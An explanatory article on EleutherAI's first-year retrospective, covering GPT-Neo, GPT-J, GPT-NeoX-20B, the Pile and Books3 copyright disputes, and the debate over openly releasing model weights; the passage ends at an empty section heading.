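# EleutherAI's one-year retrospective (2021): GPT-Neo, the Pile and the case for open models

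## What is the retrospective, and what does it say?

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that builds and studies language models, the AI programs behind modern chatbots. It began in July 2020 as a handful of volunteers on Discord, a chat platform. They wanted to make a public copy of GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced but not released. On 7 July 2021 EleutherAI marked its first birthday with a blog post, *What A Long, Strange Trip It's Been*, by Connor Leahy, Eric Hallahan, Leo Gao and Stella Biderman. Most of it consists of jokes, old chat messages and stories about broken code. In a few more serious paragraphs near the end, the four writers state that AI safety research had been a main reason for the project.

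### Language models in the summer of 2020

A language model is a program trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns a high probability to "Paris". To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that start out random. During training, the model predicts tokens across an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true next tokens more probable. People usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters. The trained parameters are called the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model, study its internals and modify it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, whether or not its data and code are public.

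Pretraining is a language model's long first training on general text. A shorter second training, called fine-tuning, then adapts the model to a particular task, and before GPT-3 this usually took thousands of labelled examples per task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, showed that a big enough model could often do without fine-tuning. The user puts some worked examples into the text, typically 10 to 100, and the model continues the pattern with its parameters unchanged. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several, which matched or beat fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory.

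GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest comparable model in early 2020, which had 17 billion. In 2018 the largest had about 100 million. OpenAI had a reason to expect that a larger model would perform better. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's loss *L*, its average prediction error, follows a power law. It falls in proportion to *N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of parameters and α is a small constant. Similar laws held for the amount of training data and computing power, in some cases across more than seven orders of magnitude. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the gain at only a few percent of the loss for each doubling of model or dataset. If each doubling cut the loss by 5%, a model about a thousand times larger (ten doublings) would still have about 60%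 of the original error. But the gains were predictable, and design details such as a network's depth or width hardly mattered within a wide range. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the best model size rose as the 0.73 power of computing power, so someone with ten times the computing power should train a model about five times as large on less than twice the data.

This was both encouraging and discouraging for amateurs, because the recipe seemed to require no secret insight, but all of it required many expensive chips.

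On 11 June 2020 OpenAI (2020) opened a service that let approved users send text to GPT-3 and get text back, but it kept the model's weights on its own machines. Customers could have a model trained further on their own examples, but they could not examine its internals. OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights: the income would pay for its research, models of this size were too costly for most people to run, and a company can cut off someone who misuses a service but cannot take back weights it has published. It also started a programme for academics, which drew tens of thousands of applicants and at first admitted very few. In September OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products. The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free*, a newsletter item from early 2021, remarked that GPT-3 had made headlines everywhere though few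 programmers had been able to try it. OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries on 18 November 2021, four months after the retrospective came out.

### From LibreAI to EleutherAI

Leahy told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that the group started as "something of a joke". It began on a Discord server that Shawn Presser ran for machine-learning enthusiasts. Leahy had seen a paper that made training very large models look almost feasible and wrote, as quoted in Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, "Hey guys, let's give OpenAI a run for their money". Another member, bmk, answered "this but unironically". Google lends its specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to researchers, and Leahy still had access to many of them from an earlier attempt to copy GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. The conversation soon filled the server's channels, so Leahy, Gao and Sid Black set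 up their own server and called it LibreAI.

Some sources date the founding to 3 July 2020 and others to 7 July. The later date is better supported, because the founders wrote the retrospective, which is dated 7 July 2021 and places the founding "on this very day one year ago". The earlier date may come from the talk on Presser's server, though that is a guess. The group replaced its first name before the end of the month. After a vote with many suggestions and few voters, Leahy announced the name EleutherAI, from *eleutheria*, ancient Greek for liberty.

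Few of the early members were professionals in the field. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper by members about how the group worked, describes them as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other disciplines. Anyone could join the server, and whoever took part and felt like a member was one. Nearly all channels were open to everybody, with a few private ones for administration. A project began when somebody got curious and ran a first experiment alone. If it looked promising, that person recruited volunteers, asked for a share of the group's computing power and perhaps got a channel, where others could read along and offer help. The paper also reports that volunteers lost interest and left work undone, and that outsiders could publish the group's ideas without credit. The group could not vet each remark in a public chat for dangerous information,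 so it relied on its members' discretion.

Accounts of the founders' motives differ. According to the retrospective, they were bored during the pandemic, had nothing better to do and did not expect to get far. Biderman later wrote in a statement to the US Senate that they saw technologies like GPT-3 as the future of AI and felt that withholding them stifled research on their limits and biases. Both accounts can be true, and the group was already citing research as a motive in early 2021, when Leahy told VentureBeat that it wanted academics to study such models and meant to do safety research of its own.

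### The first year, as its members tell it

The retrospective's story opens with a parody of the Asterix comics, in which the machine-learning world is unimpressed by GPT-3 and "one small group of indomitable nerds" holds out against the "scaling-deniers", people who doubted that bigger models would keep getting better. This is comic exaggeration, as many people were impressed. On 18 July 2020, the programmer Simon Willison (2020) was already writing of "ridiculously cool demos" from the few people invited to use GPT-3.

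The retrospective next covers what it calls the TensorFlow days. To use Google's chips, the volunteers had to write their training program, GPT-Neo, in Google's software library TensorFlow. For the model sizes they planned, they also needed a more obscure extension, Mesh TensorFlow. The chat messages from these months are mostly complaints. Black curses the library because two functions with nearly the same name do different things, and the retrospective calls the documentation a "kafkaesque nightmare".

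The model also needed training data. OpenAI had published few details of GPT-3's training text and had not released the text itself. The volunteers looked at Common Crawl, a huge public scrape of the web, but were put off by its average quality and decided to collect their own dataset, which they called the Pile. After months of work by many contributors, they published the paper describing it on New Year's Day 2021.

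The next day they announced an agreement with CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power. The group had calculated that training a model like GPT-3 would take more than two years, even with its generous supply of Google chips. CoreWeave offered enough graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training, to train one. In return, Biderman wrote on the server, EleutherAI would say "thank you" very loudly, make a smaller version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Neither side would pay the other. Biderman added that CoreWeave liked the idea of "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". The group began work on GPT-NeoX, a new program for the GPUs.

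Meanwhile, the group used the old chips to train two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. It saw them as practice for a far larger model and, by its own account, forgot about them. The weights sat on hard drives for months until the group released them on 21 March 2021. The response surprised the group. *WIRED* ran an article, others followed, and the group reports more than 100,000 downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. As an April Fools' joke, the group announced that it was becoming GooseAI and would build a search engine for geese.

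A worldwide GPU shortage then delayed the CoreWeave plan. While waiting for hardware for GPT-NeoX, members wrote a simpler program for Google's chips and used it to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model released in June 2021. The retrospective's account of the models ends there, before the group had built an open version of GPT-3. In February 2022, the group released a 20-billion-parameter model trained on CoreWeave's chips, about a ninth the size of the original target.

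The retrospective has separate sections on two offshoots. Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide had started to replicate AlphaFold2, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and by June their channel had grown into a separate server for biological research. The art channel became active after OpenAI released CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. Members used CLIP to steer image generators and found that adding "unreal engine" to a request made the pictures look much better. They also ran a bot on idle GPUs, which had made over 35,000 images by the time of writing.

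### The claims about safety

The section on the future begins with a visitor's remark that the server is an "unexpectedly terrifying place", where people chat about practical work and then banter just as happily about AI taking the Earth apart. Before turning serious, the section follows this with a joke from bmk, which compares the field to the Manhattan Project with a hundred-thousandth of the money, a staff of "random nobodies from the internet" and five Soviet Unions.

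EleutherAI's members write that people might know them as "those guys building an open source GPT-3", but that this was never their final aim. Large models were a first step towards the research they wanted to do. They consider alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, one of the most important problems of their lifetime and perhaps the most important. They call the present understanding of large models "extremely primitive" and think this is a bad sign for human safety.

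The retrospective then makes the case for publishing models in a single paragraph. It says safety research "was always a primary motivation". It argues that public access to large pretrained models will allow a great deal of research that cannot happen while companies keep the models to themselves, and that for-profit companies have "explicit incentives to downplay risks and discourage security probing". EleutherAI therefore wants to help outside safety and security researchers get and study these systems. The retrospective refers readers to a companion post, EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, for the reasoning, including whether publishing such a model does more harm than good. It cites one essay as evidence that the group had begun its own safety work, *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research.

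The retrospective gives no example to support its claim about companies, and OpenAI's conduct in 2020 only partly fits it. Brown and colleagues discussed misuse and bias at length in the GPT-3 paper, and OpenAI cited the danger of misuse as a reason to withhold the weights, so it hardly played the risk down. The claim is better supported on probing, because OpenAI decided which researchers got access and favoured those working on fairness and representation.

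The retrospective is a fairly dependable record of events because its writers quote messages sent at the time, though they chose which ones to quote. It is a poor guide to how good the models were. It gives almost no numbers apart from parameter counts, dates, downloads and the number of images, and its only statement about quality is a line in the GPT-J announcement that describes the model as comparable to a GPT-3 version of similar size.

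The retrospective closes with signed reflections by ten members, among them a web developer, an undergraduate and a doctoral student. They write about friendship, getting through the pandemic, and how much people without credentials had achieved. Biderman describes arriving in a "depressive funk" and coming back to life. Leahy calls the group "a crack in the pervasive narrative of disempowerment". Only two of the ten mention safety or alignment. Gao lists alignment among the topics of conversation on the server. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer who came because OpenAI had not yet granted access to GPT-3, writes of thinking seriously about AI safety for the first time there.

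## How were the Pile, GPT-Neo and GPT-J made, and how good were they?

By EleutherAI's own measurements, published in technical papers and release notes, the Pile was useful, GPT-Neo performed worse than GPT-3 models of its size, and GPT-J roughly matched those of its size.

### The Pile

The Pile contains 825 GiB (about 886 billion bytes) of text from 22 sources, and about 97% of it is English. Most developers at the time took all or most of their training text from Common Crawl. Gao, Biderman and colleagues argued in *The Pile* (2021) for a mixture of sources instead. Earlier research had found that varied training text helps a model with unfamiliar tasks, and that a model can learn a new field from a fairly small amount of text. By that reasoning, adding 50 GiB of court opinions would improve a model more than adding another 50 GiB of random web pages.

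The Pile's largest source, at 227 GiB, is part of Common Crawl. EleutherAI extracted the text from the raw web pages because Common Crawl's ready-made text files were of lower quality. The other sources include biomedical papers from PubMed Central, scientific preprints, code from GitHub, US court opinions, patents, film subtitles, chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system, maths problems and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Another source, OpenWebText2, contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, with the votes serving as a readily available sign of quality.

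EleutherAI repeated the sources it considered better within each pass through the Pile, so a source's share of the training text differs from its share of the files. PubMed Central holds 90.27 GiB and appears twice, so it contributes 180.55 GiB, or 14.4% of the 1,254.20 GiB total for all 22 sources. By file size alone, it would make up 10.9%. The Common Crawl text appears once, so its share falls from 27.5% of the files to 18.1% of the training text.

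To compare models on this text, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of error that does not depend on how a model cuts text into tokens. A model with long tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token looks worse even if it predicts the text as a whole equally well. They therefore used bits per byte:

bits per byte = (*L*_T / *L*_B) × ℓ / ln 2

Here ℓ is the average loss per token, *L*_T is the length of the text in tokens and *L*_B is its length in bytes. Dividing by ln 2 converts the loss to bits, and multiplying by tokens per byte gives the loss per byte. GPT-2's tokenizer produces 0.29335 tokens per byte on the Pile, or one token for every 3.4 bytes. A model with a loss of 2.2 per token scores 0.29335 × 2.2 / 0.693, or about 0.93 bits per byte. Ordinary text files use eight bits per byte, so a compression program built on that model could store the text in less than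 an eighth of the space.

### Did the mixture help?

Gao and colleagues trained three identical models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 GB of text from a different corpus: the Pile, CC-100 (a filtered version of Common Crawl) and raw Common Crawl. They first removed training passages that overlapped with the test texts. One test, WikiText, consists of Wikipedia articles and is scored by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. In another test, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage from a novel.

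| Training text | Pile test data (bits per byte, lower is better) | WikiText (perplexity, lower is better) | LAMBADA (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.943 | 5.59 | 50.1% |
| CC-100 | 1.329 | 8.27 | 49.7% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 1.128 | 11.75 | 43.8% |

The model trained on the Pile has a large lead in the first column, but that column uses the Pile's own test data, which favours it. WikiText favours it too, since Wikipedia is one of the Pile's 22 sources. On LAMBADA, models trained on the Pile and CC-100 performed about the same, even though the Pile contains many novels, and CC-100 did slightly better by perplexity. Both clearly beat raw Common Crawl. These results are good evidence that training on the Pile helps a model predict the kinds of text it contains, but only weak evidence of anything broader.

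Training on the Pile could still help a model a lot with specialised text. Gao and colleagues compared a small model trained on the Pile with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, using access and credits from OpenAI. They measured both on the Pile's test data in bits per byte, where lower is better. GPT-3 scored 0.62 on OpenWebText2, which resembles its own training text, against the small model's 0.99. But the small model scored 0.63 on biomedical papers to GPT-3's 0.65, and 1.52 on maths problems to GPT-3's 2.02. Both scored 0.56 on GitHub code. The comparison is rough because GPT-3 was scored on only a tenth of the test data, but a model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters would not be expected to come close.

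In the table, raw Common Crawl surprisingly beat CC-100 on the Pile's test data. Gao and colleagues suspected the cause was CC-100's filter, which loses variety by discarding pages that look either too much or too little like Wikipedia. Filters later improved, and in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text from several corpora, including the Pile. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered set of web pages, did best on most tests. The group's low opinion of Common Crawl was fair for the versions it could get in 2020, but it does not hold for web text in general.

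### GPT-Neo and GPT-J

EleutherAI trained the two GPT-Neo models on Google's chips and released them in March 2021. They were the weakest of its models for their size. GPT-J, released in June, did much better, in large part because of new software.

Ben Wang wrote that software, Mesh Transformer JAX, which replaced the Mesh TensorFlow code that had been so frustrating to work with. Aran Komatsuzaki proposed the model and chose its overall design, staying close to the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. GPT-J has 6.05 billion parameters in 28 layers and can take in 2,048 tokens at a time.

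GPT-J tracks word order differently from GPT-3. Both models use attention, which computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one by comparing lists of numbers that represent the tokens. GPT-3 learns a separate list of numbers for each position in the text and adds it to the list for the token there. GPT-J uses rotary embeddings, which rotate part of each token's list by an angle that grows with the token's position. The positions of two tokens then affect their comparison only through the distance between them. Komatsuzaki credited rotary embeddings with slightly better performance.

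Another change made training about 15% faster. Each layer of GPT-3 performs attention and then runs a second calculation, called the feed-forward layer, on the result. GPT-J runs both at once and adds the results, so the chips exchange data less often. Komatsuzaki reported that GPT-J processed 151,000 tokens a second, against 148,000 for GPT-Neo 2.7B on the same hardware, although GPT-J is more than twice as large. GPT-J was trained for about five weeks on 402 billion tokens.

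*GPT-J 6B*, EleutherAI's notes accompanying the download, compares the models on LAMBADA and three other tests. These are Winogrande (working out which of two things a sentence refers to, where guessing gives 50%), HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation out of four, where guessing gives 25%) and PIQA (practical knowledge of everyday objects). The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | LAMBADA | Winogrande | HellaSwag | PIQA | Training computation (operations) |
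|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 62.2% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 73.0% | 6.8 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 67.1% | 62.3% | 62.8% | 75.6% | 4.8 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-J 6B | 69.7% | 65.3% | 66.1% | 76.5% | 1.5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 70.3% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 78.0% | 1.2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 175B | 76.2% | 70.2% | 78.9% | 81.0% | 3.1 × 10²³ |

GPT-Neo 2.7B trailed its GPT-3 counterpart by up to seven points despite using more computation. GPT-J stayed within 1.5 points of GPT-3 6.7B on every test and beat it on one. The full GPT-3, which used about twenty times as much computation, remained well ahead of both.

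These GPT-3 figures come from OpenAI, which may have set up the tests a little differently. But EleutherAI also tested Curie, a version of GPT-3 on OpenAI's service, with the same program it used for GPT-J. It believed Curie was the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Curie's scores were again close to GPT-J's, at 69.3% on LAMBADA and 68.5% on HellaSwag. Some test questions may also have been in the training text, which is harder to rule out. EleutherAI had not removed them from the Pile before training GPT-J, and OpenAI had failed to remove some of them from GPT-3's data.

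Komatsuzaki's samples illustrate GPT-J's abilities better than the percentages do. Given one multiplication problem, GPT-J made up a series of addition and subtraction problems and solved them all. Asked to prove a simple theorem about groups, it wrote nonsense that looked like a proof. Asked for facts about geese, it wrote that they can fly 1,000 miles per hour. Later research found that GPT-J does best on the sums that appear most often in the Pile, which makes its arithmetic less impressive.

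### The GPT-3-sized model that became GPT-NeoX-20B

CoreWeave's cluster was not ready until the second half of 2021, and EleutherAI used it to train a model with 20 billion parameters rather than GPT-3's 175 billion.

The cluster had twelve servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each. A model of this size, plus the extra numbers needed for training, does not fit on one GPU. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) explain in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they spread each copy over a server's eight GPUs by dividing the layers into four consecutive groups and splitting each group's calculations between two GPUs. The twelve servers worked on different text at the same time and combined their adjustments to the model. Each GPU performed about 117 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the 96 GPUs would have needed about 320 days to do the computation that went into GPT-3. The group blamed the chip shortage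 for its delays, but this computing time alone would be enough to explain why it trained a smaller model.

The run had several problems, which EleutherAI described in a second retrospective. The volunteers wanted to keep every copy of the model saved during training, but they had set up too small a disk and had to move the files by hand. They forgot more than once, and the run crashed. A coding mistake also gave each layer two separate normalisation steps (which keep the numbers in a workable range) instead of the shared one in the design. By the time anyone noticed, it was too late to start again, though small experiments suggested that the mistake made no difference.

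EleutherAI had planned to train GPT-NeoX-20B for one pass through the Pile, around 300 billion tokens. The loss was still falling, so the group continued until late January, stopping after 400 billion tokens by its own account. (The training settings that Black and colleagues list, 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens, come to 472 billion.) The decision turned out to be lucky. A few months later, DeepMind contradicted the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, reporting that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. It recommended roughly 20 tokens per parameter, about what GPT-NeoX-20B had received, while GPT-3 had received fewer than two.

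CoreWeave also benefited from the agreement. On 2 February 2022, it announced that customers could use the model through GooseAI, a commercial service named after EleutherAI's April Fools' joke (CoreWeave, 2022). As a favour to its donors, EleutherAI waited a week before releasing the weights to the public on 9 February, under a licence that allows commercial use (EleutherAI, 2022). Anyone with two high-end gaming GPUs could run the model, but fine-tuning it required far more hardware.

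Black and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B mainly against FairSeq 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. GPT-NeoX-20B was better in 22 of 32 evaluations, worse in four and not clearly different in six. Its worst result was on HellaSwag, where it fell far behind FairSeq 13B, and the group could not explain why. It was also better at learning from examples, as five worked examples in the prompt raised its average score by 6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for FairSeq 13B. The group could not afford to run the same comparison on GPT-3. In the group's first published figures, GPT-NeoX-20B got 72.0% on LAMBADA and the largest GPT-3 got 75.2%, but a bug in the code that merged GPT-NeoX-20B's files had lowered some of its early scores.

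Small differences on such tests are somewhat unreliable, because scores can depend on how answers are checked. In one multiple-choice exam, the standard method checks which letter, A to D, the model assigns the highest probability. When EleutherAI checked the text of the answers instead, scores rose by about as much as they do when a model grows from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

When it was released, GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest language model that anyone could freely download. By the end of 2022 it was tied for sixth. The largest freely downloadable model was by then as big as GPT-3, a size EleutherAI never trained.

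### Books3

Books3 has caused more trouble than the Pile's other 21 sources together. It is a collection of 196,640 books from Bibliotik, a private site for sharing pirated books. Shawn Presser, on whose Discord server the group had begun, made the collection available in 2020. After weighting, it makes up 12% of the Pile. Gao and colleagues wanted it because they considered long texts such as books invaluable for research on how models handle distant context and for teaching models to tell a coherent story.

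The Pile's creators disclosed where the books came from. They generally documented doubtful material and left most of it in. They rated each source on whether the text was publicly available, whether its use complied with the host's terms of service and whether its authors had consented. In their table, Books3 and four other sources, including YouTube subtitles, meet only the public availability criterion. They argued that these collections were already widely circulated, so including them did little further harm.

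EleutherAI argued that copying for non-profit purposes was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. It also argued that turning books into training data was transformative, meaning that it served a quite different purpose from the original, and that models needed the full text. The non-profit argument could not help the companies that downloaded the Pile. EleutherAI also noted that distributing a dataset may infringe copyright even if training on it does not, a point other developers had mostly ignored.

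Rights holders began to act in earnest in 2023. That August an anti-piracy group got Books3 taken offline, and others have used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law on removing infringing material from the internet, against copies of the Pile. The books had already spread widely by then. Willison's *Anthropic wins a major fair use victory for AI* quotes a judge's finding that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic and a lead author of the GPT-3 paper, downloaded Books3 in January or February 2021 knowing it was pirated. That was within weeks of the Pile's publication.

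The judge in that case, William Alsup, ruled in 2025 that training Anthropic's Claude models on the books was fair use. According to Publishers Weekly, he ruled that building a permanent library from pirated copies from Books3 and similar sites was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), though these don't necessarily include the ones in Books3.

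Meta has admitted using parts of Books3 to train its first two Llama models, and a different judge ruled in 2025 that this training was also fair use. How Meta got its pirated books is still unresolved. Such books are usually downloaded with BitTorrent, which normally sends pieces of a file to other users during the download, so whoever uses it may also be distributing the books. Van der Sar reports in *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset* that in October 2026 the plaintiffs cited testimony from a former Meta researcher who had downloaded the Pile this way. Meta replied that he might have done so for himself or another employer. A trial in one of the related cases is due in spring 2027. Nvidia faces similar accusations of passing on pirated books, and *Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 a judge allowed the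 writers suing it to amend their complaint.

Two judges have accepted the Pile paper's view that training is fair use, at least for the books in their cases. Neither ruling settled whether a non-profit may give such a collection to the public, as EleutherAI did.

### A Pile without the pirated books

In June 2025 Kandpal and colleagues, including Biderman and several others from EleutherAI, released the Common Pile v0.1. It holds 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose, including commercial ones.

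Much of the work was checking licences. People often repost copyrighted text under a free licence they have no right to grant, so the group used only sources where it was confident that the copyright holder had chosen the licence. For web pages, it searched for Creative Commons notices, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a notice may apply only to a single photograph on the page. It also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels and transcribed 470,000 hours of speech. The books are either old ones whose copyright has expired or newer ones released by their publishers under open licences.

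In the 1.7-billion-parameter comparison, the model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat the one trained on the original Pile on all but two tests. The group then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Comma v0.1-1T, on a trillion tokens from the Common Pile and compared it with models of the same size and token count, including the first Llama. Comma won on more than half of the tests. It was strong on factual knowledge and especially on programming, but weak on HellaSwag and PIQA, perhaps because hobby sites and personal blogs seldom carry open licences. A version trained on two trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2.

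A developer could therefore have matched the early Llama models without Books3. It is less certain that open text can take a model much further. To reach two trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and repetition brings diminishing returns. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests.

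## Why did EleutherAI think release was right, and do its reasons hold?

EleutherAI makes its detailed case for publishing models in the retrospective's companion post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* The group is "quite certain" that building and releasing a model like GPT-3 is good for society on balance. It argues that safety researchers need such models, that OpenAI did nearly all the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, and that withholding models does not protect public debate from manipulation.

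### Safety research needs large models

The argument about research goes roughly like this:

1. Some important safety research is possible only with access to large pretrained models.
2. The first AI system that transforms society may be little more than a scaled-up language model, and nobody understands well enough how such a system could be dangerous.
3. Models of GPT-3's size cannot cause a global catastrophe.
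4. So publishing a model of that size lets researchers study the danger before it arrives.

EleutherAI argues that GPT-3 is safe in this sense because it exists and no malicious AI has taken over. That is decent evidence that a model of this size will not seize control by itself, but weaker evidence about what people might do with the weights, because OpenAI had not released them.

Researchers need a model's weights to study what goes on inside it (interpretability), which they can't do through a service that only returns text. The weights matter less for research on how models behave. Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of GPT-3-like models for the think tank Rethink Priorities in 2022, judged that services like OpenAI's were already enough for much of this work, partly because the models resemble one another. Having the weights still removes limits on how much text researchers can generate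 and how they can fine-tune the model. Cottier guessed that open access to OPT-175B and BLOOM, two models of about GPT-3's size released in 2022, would at least double the output of relevant research.

Some alignment researchers doubted that the models had to be large. Leahy recalled in a 2022 interview that they had told him to use GPT-2 and asked him to name three experiments that required a bigger model. He replied that he could, but that the question missed the point because he had learned most of what he knew from building large models and looking at them closely. The companion post's answer is more specific: some abilities, such as learning from examples in the prompt, become noticeable only in large models. Even so, interpretability researchers found uses for GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which were far smaller than GPT-3, so much of the benefit did not depend on copying GPT-3 at full size.

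EleutherAI also said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, which was only about 117 times the size of GPT-2. EleutherAI did not specify in the post where between GPT-3 and a quadrillion parameters it would stop. Leahy later gave a stricter version of the rule, under which EleutherAI would not release any model that surpassed the state of the art.

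### Was 99% of the damage already done?

EleutherAI's case that withholding comes too late has these steps:

1. The GPT-3 paper showed that a simple recipe and enough money produce such a model.
2. Well-funded groups will therefore build their own, whatever anyone else withholds.
3. The most dangerous 1% of actors will cause more than 99% of the damage.
4. So withholding a model cannot prevent most of the harm, but it does keep the model from people who would study it or use it well.

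EleutherAI estimates, without giving a calculation, that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done the moment the paper came out. As evidence that others would build such models, it lists six that companies and institutes in several countries had already trained. Two of them, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, are older than the GPT-3 paper, so the paper cannot have prompted them, though they do show that OpenAI had capable competitors. EleutherAI adds that if volunteers with donated chips can build such a model, almost anyone can, but it had not built a model of GPT-3's size when it wrote this.

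Cottier estimated how much difference publication makes. His estimates are also guesses, but he based them on project timelines and conversations with people who had trained large models. He gave 90% intervals, the ranges he thought 90% likely to contain the true value.

| What developers publish | Effect | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training settings | Computing cost saved in copying GPT-3 | 8% (about $440,000) | 1% to 20% ($68,000 to $1.6 million) |
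| GPT-3's training settings | Time saved on GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code (hypothetical) | Time saved on GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code (hypothetical) | Time saved on Meta's OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to process them (hypothetical) | Time saved on GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| The weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM | Faster progress on particular tasks | Half a month | 0 to 2 months |

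These numbers partly support EleutherAI's argument. Cottier concluded that the details in research papers did more to spread the technology than code, data or weights that came out much later. He was 90% confident that publishing training code after such a delay speeds up the leading developers' next models by no more than a month. Google and DeepMind had built better models than GPT-3 before anyone could download a model of GPT-3's size, so they had little to learn from the copies.

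However, the estimates do not support a figure as high as 99%. The volunteers worked on GPT-NeoX-20B for a little over a year, and two months is a substantial part of that time. In addition, Cottier was estimating time and money, which are hard to convert into damage.

His figures also show that withholding slows some people more than others. Access to OpenAI's code would have saved EleutherAI about four times as much time as it would have saved Meta, which had more engineers and more experience. That fits EleutherAI's complaint that secrecy mainly hurts researchers with few resources, but secrecy must also slow harmful users with few resources. The companion post cites an OpenAI estimate that its lead over other developers was at most about six months. But people who could not train their own model waited about two years for a free one of GPT-3's size, until Meta began sharing OPT-175B with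 researchers in May 2022.

The argument therefore depends heavily on who the most dangerous 1% are. Withholding a model hardly affects governments and rich organisations, but it may greatly affect any individuals among them who hold a grudge and have to rent a computer.

### Public debate and GPT-4chan

EleutherAI's remaining argument concerns propaganda, fake accounts and other attempts to manipulate what the public believes:

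1. Language models are only the latest of many tools for manipulation, and cheap troll farms and the algorithms that choose what people see on social media are more serious threats.
2. Nobody can keep language models away from determined manipulators.
3. Lasting protection has to come from studying the attacks and developing defences.
4. So restricting the models hampers that research and leaves the public no safer.

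EleutherAI calls language models "Photoshop for text" and notes that nobody dealt with faked pictures by banning Photoshop. It suspects companies of security theatre, since offering a model only through a paid service costs them almost nothing and lets them say they have contributed to safety.

The suspicion is reasonable, given that OpenAI named income as one of its reasons for selling access. The rest of the argument has gaps. A new tool can do harm even if worse ones already exist. The comparison with Photoshop overlooks that a person has to edit each picture, while a language model can write thousands of messages unattended. Defences also take time to develop, and delaying release could provide some of that time.

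OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions over several months. With the last version, it published a survey by its partners at Cornell University, who had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. So once the 774-million version was public, people already had a model whose text was almost as credible as the full model's. The survey did not measure the effect of producing such text in bulk.

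The best-known misuse of an EleutherAI model came a year after GPT-J's release. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on millions of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan that is notorious for racism and other hatred, and called the result GPT-4chan. In June 2022 he let it post on /pol/ through a bot, unsupervised and without telling the other users what it was. Most did not realise they were arguing with a program. Kilcher also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, which first restricted and then disabled access to them. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning what he had done.

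Kilcher, working alone with a public dataset, turned GPT-J into a hate-speech generator called GPT-4chan and used it on strangers. He needed nobody's permission, whereas OpenAI could have closed the account of a customer who did this with GPT-3. Hugging Face could stop further downloads from its site but could not recall copies people already had.

The episode is much weaker evidence of harm to public debate. The bot posted on a board already full of similar material, and no one has shown that it changed anybody's opinions or made the board worse. Kilcher was a researcher looking for a reaction, whereas a propagandist would have kept quiet about the bot. The episode is only a small counterexample to the idea that only well-funded groups matter.

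### What the critics said

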